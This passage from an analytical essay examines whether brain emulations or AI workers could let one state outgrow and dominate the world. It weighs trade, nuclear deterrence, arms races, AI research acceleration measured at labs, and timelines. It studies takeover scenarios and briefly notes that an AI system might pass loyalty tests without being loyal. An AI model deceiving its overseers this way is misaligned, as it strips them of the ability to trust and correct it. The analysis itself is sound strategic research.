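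The leader could do this without attacking anyone. But the equation assumes that each country grows alone. If the United States had 25 per cent of the world's output and everyone else traded with each other, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. The leader therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow the rest on its own. Forethought thinks this is plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent.

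No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines and materials from many countries. Forethought suggests that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that expected its output to double every year might accept this, because it would recover in about a year and a half. But that is much too long for a takeover within days.

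Forethought worries most that other countries could copy the leader. They could take its products apart, hire people who understand them or steal the designs. The leader would also have good reasons to share its technology. If it had a huge number of researchers but ordinary factories, it could earn a lot by telling German factories how to make robots, and many of the new robots would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a small group that had seized power might do this.

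Forethought also considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of equipment when the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If its equipment doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. At one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years. If Shulman's private project grew at similar rates, it would have to keep its monopoly and avoid government interference for just as long.

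The podcast notes for Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could be thirty years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. This would make sense if growth continued to depend on new technology, since rich economies have recently taken about thirty years to double. It doesn't follow if the leader has only built more of the same factories, as in Binder's calculation, because it could then have twice as many weapons without having more advanced ones.

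### Other countries' nuclear weapons

Shulman conceded that an attack on the leading state would mean nuclear war, "as it would today". But another nuclear power could also use its weapons if the leading state tried to conquer it. In Shulman's next step, the leading state extends its control to the rest of the planet. It would have to remove this threat to do so, and he doesn't mention how it could.

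Writers on AI call the ability to overcome all such resistance a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way in every area of power indefinitely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that even superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it stopped rivals from credibly threatening nuclear retaliation.

A larger economy alone doesn't give a country control of the planet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up things it cares about deeply. A country whose economy started level with a rival's and doubled every year would need a lead of almost four years to gain an advantage that large. Winter-Levy says disputes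 between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side will accept more risk. A country fighting for its survival will probably accept a lot of risk.

The ability to strike back after an attack protects such a country. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, explains that nuclear powers keep different kinds of weapons in different places so that some will survive. Some are extremely hard to find. Nuclear submarines, for example, are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other.

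An attacker would need to be almost perfect. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, Russia or China could still do enormous damage with 5 per cent of its arsenal. If a plan had twenty independent parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them worked would be only 82 per cent. Nobody could test the whole plan in advance, and Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese weapon.

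Emulations might give better advice than today's AI systems, and a government would have good reason to trust copies of its own experts. But emulations couldn't work out where a rival had moved its weapons yesterday, even with a thousand years to think. They would need new information, and probably a lot of new equipment to collect it.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that cheap intellectual labour could still overcome deterrence. Attackers have usually had the advantage over missile defences because stopping a missile costs more than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the country with the missiles can always afford to add more. Pimpale thinks AI could do most of the design and paperwork that makes military equipment expensive. If stopping the missile then cost only $100,000, the defence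 would have the advantage.

This could weaken deterrence without any new physics. Emulations could do the same desk work if they were cheap enough to run. But Pimpale describes several huge construction projects and expects the lower costs by the mid-2030s. The state would still have to build everything, and rivals would see much of the work. Before the project was finished, they could build more weapons, try to disrupt it or ask for a treaty.

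If a state advanced very fast, its rivals might have too little time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence has survived partly because technology has moved slowly enough for rivals to protect their weapons. Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy, also writes that sudden progress in AI could open dangerous windows of vulnerability. But fast research alone would give the state only better designs, and its rivals could respond while it spent months or years building them.

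In a 2010 paper, Shulman describes another way emulations might weaken deterrence. In his example, two powers can each destroy the other, but whichever strikes first would lose only 90 per cent of its population. Ordinary people would never accept that loss. A superorganism might, because it could restore its dead members from saved states on new computers. If so, threatening to kill them wouldn't deter it.

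Shulman's example leaves out how long rebuilding would take. A state that lost 90 per cent of its computers and factories would need more than three doublings to replace them, which would take over three years at one doubling a year. Any third country could overtake it in that time. The humans in charge of the state would also die in the war, unless they had already handed power to the emulations.

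Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the state might gain control over many of them without fighting the countries that do. It would then have an empire, but it wouldn't be a singleton while any other country could threaten to destroy it.

### Arms race or trade

Hanson thought the greatest danger was that people would expect a war. In his post *Total Tech Wars*, he wrote that any new technology creates winners and losers, so anyone can describe it as a battle. If one powerful group believes that the winner will take everything, it stops sharing and trading, and others have to do the same to protect themselves. Hanson saw no special connection between emulation and war, because a cheap worker, unlike a nuclear weapon, is useful in peacetime. Companies and countries would adopt emulations as they adopt other things that save money. He also warned that governments have wasted a great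 deal on technology races because they overestimate the advantage of coming first.

Shulman replied that emulation would weaken the usual reasons for peace. A powerful country can normally gain more by trading with foreigners or taxing them than by harming them. If emulations worked for less than it costs to feed a person, foreign labour would no longer be worth much. He expected most leading states to disarm others first, and to kill only to stop them from developing the same technology.

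But Forethought's argument about German factories suggests that trade would be most valuable at the beginning, when the leader has far more researchers than machines. The state in Shulman's scenario would be attacking its best potential customers and suppliers when it needed them most. Its incentive to attack would be stronger later, when it could make everything itself, but by then other countries would have had more time to catch up.

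Yudkowsky thought the technology determines whether expectations matter. If progress is gradual enough, nobody can take over even if everyone keeps secrets, while sudden jumps may give somebody the chance to take over even if everyone shares. Between these extremes, the leader can dominate only if countries stop sharing, so fear of a race can create one. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in this middle category and AI among the sudden jumps. Emulation seems closest to the middle because early emulations would need so much hardware, although a large stock of cheap computers could make the jump more sudden.

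Miller described how the United States and China could end up racing to develop emulation even if both preferred to go slowly and carefully, because each would be better off taking risks to win, whatever the other did. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that winning would be worth so much, since an advanced AI might be decisive against a country with today's technology but not against one only slightly behind. It also predicts that countries that fear losing will resort to sabotage or even military attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that such countries might accept a risk of nuclear war if they thought the winner would threaten their survival.

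Rival states could act long before the first emulation worked. Scanning a human brain quickly would take tens of thousands of microscopes, and running the resulting emulations would take enormous data centres, so a rival's intelligence agency would have a good chance of noticing. The state developing emulations might finish its last steps in days, but only after years of preparation that other countries could interrupt.

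Shulman's preferred answer was a treaty with inspections. Pimpale points out that a leader has little reason to sign one if only its rivals would benefit. Annual inspections would also be almost useless against emulations running at a thousandfold speed-up, because a secret project could do six weeks' work in an hour. Shulman's idea of joint teams of emulated inspectors would help, but only once countries had emulations. Until then, human inspectors could count microscopes and computer chips. Governments would probably find it easier to agree to such inspections while none of them knew who would win.

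## The same argument with AI systems as the workers

Shulman's workers are copies of people, but most people who make this kind of argument today have AI systems in mind. One reason is that AI will probably come first. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. The 2026 memo on emulation forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even with AI's help, emulation would then take at least another six months or so, and companies would keep improving their AI in the meantime.

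The other reason is cost. The memo's design uses 20,000 H100 chips, which rent for about $2 an hour each, so running one emulation costs about $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. A model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would need hours to write the same document, at about a million times the cost by the memo's estimate.

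That comparison assumes the two documents are equally good. The gap would also shrink if models kept growing. If the leading models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each, one emulation's chips could run only 200 of them. Distillation might let emulations run on much less hardware, but the memo's author doubts they would ever be as efficient as the models, because much of what a brain computes has nothing to do with abstract thought.

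### What changes when the workers are AI

Copying works at least as well for AI as for emulations. A developer trains a model once, and every copy starts with everything the model learned. The copies also share its blind spots, as emulated copies of one scientist would.

An emulation's synapses change as it learns, so each copy needs its own 3.5 million gigabytes of memory. An AI model's stored connections normally stay fixed while it works, so one copy of the model can handle many jobs at once, with only a little extra memory for each. The drawback is that a worker's experience doesn't change the model, so other workers can learn what it learned only if they read its notes or the developer retrains the model.

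An AI model is also easier to steal than an emulation because its file is smaller. A model that runs on 16 H100s takes up at most 1,280 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in about 17 minutes at ten gigabits a second. Copying an emulation at that speed would take over a month. A state that relied on AI workers might therefore lose its lead sooner than Shulman's state would.

An accurate emulation of an engineer can do whatever the engineer can do. AI's abilities are much less even. It can write a huge formal proof in days and still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. So a "person-year" of AI labour could be worth many human years in one job and almost nothing in another.

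The state would also lose its main reason for trusting the workers. Shulman's state picks people whose loyalty it can judge from their past, and their copies start with the same motives. An AI system's motives come from its training, and it has no earlier life for the state to check. The state could still run loyalty tests, but a clever enough system might pass them without being loyal.

Factories and nuclear submarines are the same obstacles for AI systems as for emulations. However, AI solves one problem with construction. Emulations are far too expensive to control Binder's robots, but a copy of an AI model costs $16 to $32 an hour in chips, and several robots might share it.

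### A billion person-years of AI labour

The memo forecasts 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which would be enough to run 2.5 to 5 million copies of a leading model. How much work those copies could do depends on how many workers share each copy and how fast each worker is.

The Fermat project gives a rough idea of speed. Dozens of agents produced six billion tokens in 11 days, or about 105 tokens a second each if there were 60 agents. A person who takes four hours to write a 2,000-word document, which is about 3,000 tokens, produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so each agent wrote about 500 times faster. But most of what the agents wrote was not finished work. They used about 460 tokens for every line of the proof, and a line is usually much shorter than that. If each token of finished work takes ten tokens of reasoning and drafts, the speed-up is about 50.

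Prices suggest that several workers share each copy. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, an agent writing at that speed produces $4 to $11 worth of text an hour, less than it costs to rent the chips for one copy. We can't tell from this how many workers share a copy, so the table includes several possible numbers. It assumes 5 million copies of the model, running on all the world's AI chips.

| Workers per copy of the model | Speed-up | Equivalent real-time workers | Time to do a billion person-years |
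|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 250 million | 4 years |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 billion | 5 months |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 billion | 29 days |
| 50 | 500 | 125 billion | 3 days |

Emulations would need 100,000 years on the same chips. The bottom row matches Shulman's "days", but only for work that needs no thinking beyond the finished text. A project with 1 per cent of the world's chips would need eight years even on the third row's assumptions.

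In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold a year and each unit of it could do about ten times as much work as a year earlier. If that growth continued, the workforce in the third row would reach 120 billion real-time workers in a little over eight months. Companies may prefer to use some of those gains to run better models, which would mean fewer but more capable workers.

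Crowding reduces these totals just as it does for emulations. The third row has 250 million workers at a fiftyfold speed-up. With the parallelisation exponent λ at 0.6, they would get as much done as 5.5 million people whose work never overlapped, about a thirteenth of what Shulman's large team would achieve. Each would have only 150 days of thinking time in three days. A problem with a thousand sequential steps, each taking one person a week, would take them 20 weeks.

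So AI is far closer than emulation to supplying the labour, but at today's speeds it would still be slow at any problem with a long chain of steps.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to measure their own version of Shulman's self-improvement loop, which nobody can measure for emulations. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share had been under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

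The figure counts work that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models. It doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is more striking than the level, provided the models rated the work the same way throughout.

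In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured only how well a model chooses experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 human experts. The model or expert described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which wrote the code and ran it on one H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, so it could reach in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. With only eight tasks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4.

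This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear sign of acceleration, so recent models have mostly improved in how quickly they reach good results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. They found no components that were new to the research literature, either in these submissions or in the experts'. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a new method, so this test can't show whether AI could invent one in a longer project.

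Progress was also easier to measure on these tasks than in most research, because each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the tasks without scores.

Some of the results bear on Kelly's argument that thinking can't replace experiments. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn described 1,173 experiments to several models and asked them to predict the scores. They compared the models with a naive guess that the score will be the same as last time, and with the best accuracy that random variation allows. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two, and on the current trend they would close 90 per cent of it by about October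 2030. For now, though, extra thinking seems to help only a little. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments improved its efficiency by 38 per cent, and that could be chance.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the whole loop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary of METR's main result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain it.

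The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

If the pace really has doubled, the researchers' own work has probably sped up by much more. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the pace of AI progress, since they also need computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it had seen, or roughly fortyfold if that gain was fourfold. By Amdahl's law, if a fortyfold speed-up only doubles the pace, even infinitely fast researchers would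 barely more than double it. METR's result fits Redwood's guess better, unless Anthropic's staff have become far more than four times as productive.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The term refers to a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

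These measurements are good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. They don't give a value for r, the returns to research, which determines whether the acceleration would continue once AI did all the work.

### When the workers might arrive

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI could do all this work. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is near the early end. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

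Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Such estimates can be very uncertain, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that progress on eight small tasks carries over to research on thousands of chips, where experiments are slower and success is harder to judge.

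The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He still gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is a harder target than replacing AI researchers, so the two forecasts are closer than the dates suggest.

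Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the arrival date matters so much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the contrast between the Fermat proof and Epoch's tests.

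Their argument about organisations is stronger for an ordinary economy than for Shulman's state. A government could order its own ministries and factories to use AI without waiting for thousands of companies to see the benefit. It would still depend on foreign suppliers, and on officials who had to learn which of the AI's plans to trust. None of these forecasts gives a reason to expect new infrastructure within days of the workers' arrival.

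### Running trusted people faster

Emulations might still be worth building because their motives could be easier to trust than an AI's. The researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, has proposed a crash programme to emulate human brains, which he thought might succeed before 2040 with unlimited money. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the LessWrong user jacobjacob in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The hope is that emulated researchers, running at many times human speed, could work on making AI safe. Developers could also use AI for this research, but they would first have to trust it. An emulation of a trustworthy person might be safer, and people would have a better chance of noticing if something went wrong with it.

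The dialogue roughly estimates that the microscopes needed to scan a brain would cost $120 billion. A laboratory would swell the brain tissue to 11 times its original width in each direction, expanding it from 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres. Scanning that volume in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes of the speed davidad had in mind, at $200,000 each. The memo's design needs about 1/375 as much microscope time, but it relies on microscopes that nobody has built yet.

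Powerful X-ray machines called synchrotrons might do the scan for about $3 billion. They can show the shapes of neurons, but they can distinguish very few of the proteins that control how neurons respond to signals. The cheap scan therefore works only if researchers can infer those proteins from a neuron's shape. Davidad thought it about 70 per cent likely that these proteins would be a serious obstacle. The dialogue also leaves open a worse possibility, that an emulation might be unable to form new memories.

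According to the memo, the proposal is unlikely to help. AI would probably arrive first, and each emulation would be very expensive and run at no more than about five times human speed. Small errors in the emulation could matter a great deal, since drugs and minor genetic differences can noticeably change how a person thinks. An emulation of a trusted colleague might therefore think as if drunk. Even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay trustworthy in such a strange situation, and developers can inspect an AI system's internal workings more easily than a brain's.

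The cost of emulations is a weaker objection than it looks, because if safety research consists of many steps in sequence, hiring more people won't finish it sooner, however cheap they are. If governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI for three years, and emulations running at five times human speed were ready after one, the emulated researchers would have ten years of thinking time before the pause ended, compared with three for human researchers.

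The memo's author agrees that a pause is the best case for emulations, but doubts that spending money on them now would make much difference. On the memo's estimate, $100 million would bring them forward by about 0.3 months. That helps only if the pause would have collapsed during exactly that time. If a pause has a chance h of ending each month, the benefit of having emulations Δ months earlier is roughly

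hΔ × e^(−hT)

where T is the number of months they take to build. The benefit is greatest when h = 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, that is a 0.9 per cent better chance of having emulations before the pause ends. The author thinks 0.3 per cent is more realistic, and puts the chance of a world that both agrees to a pause and has a real use for emulations at about 1 per cent.

The 12-month estimate is also optimistic, because it depends on very advanced AI doing most of the research. If governments paused AI before it was that capable, emulation would take about 22 years on Schons's schedule, and the pause would have to last at least that long.
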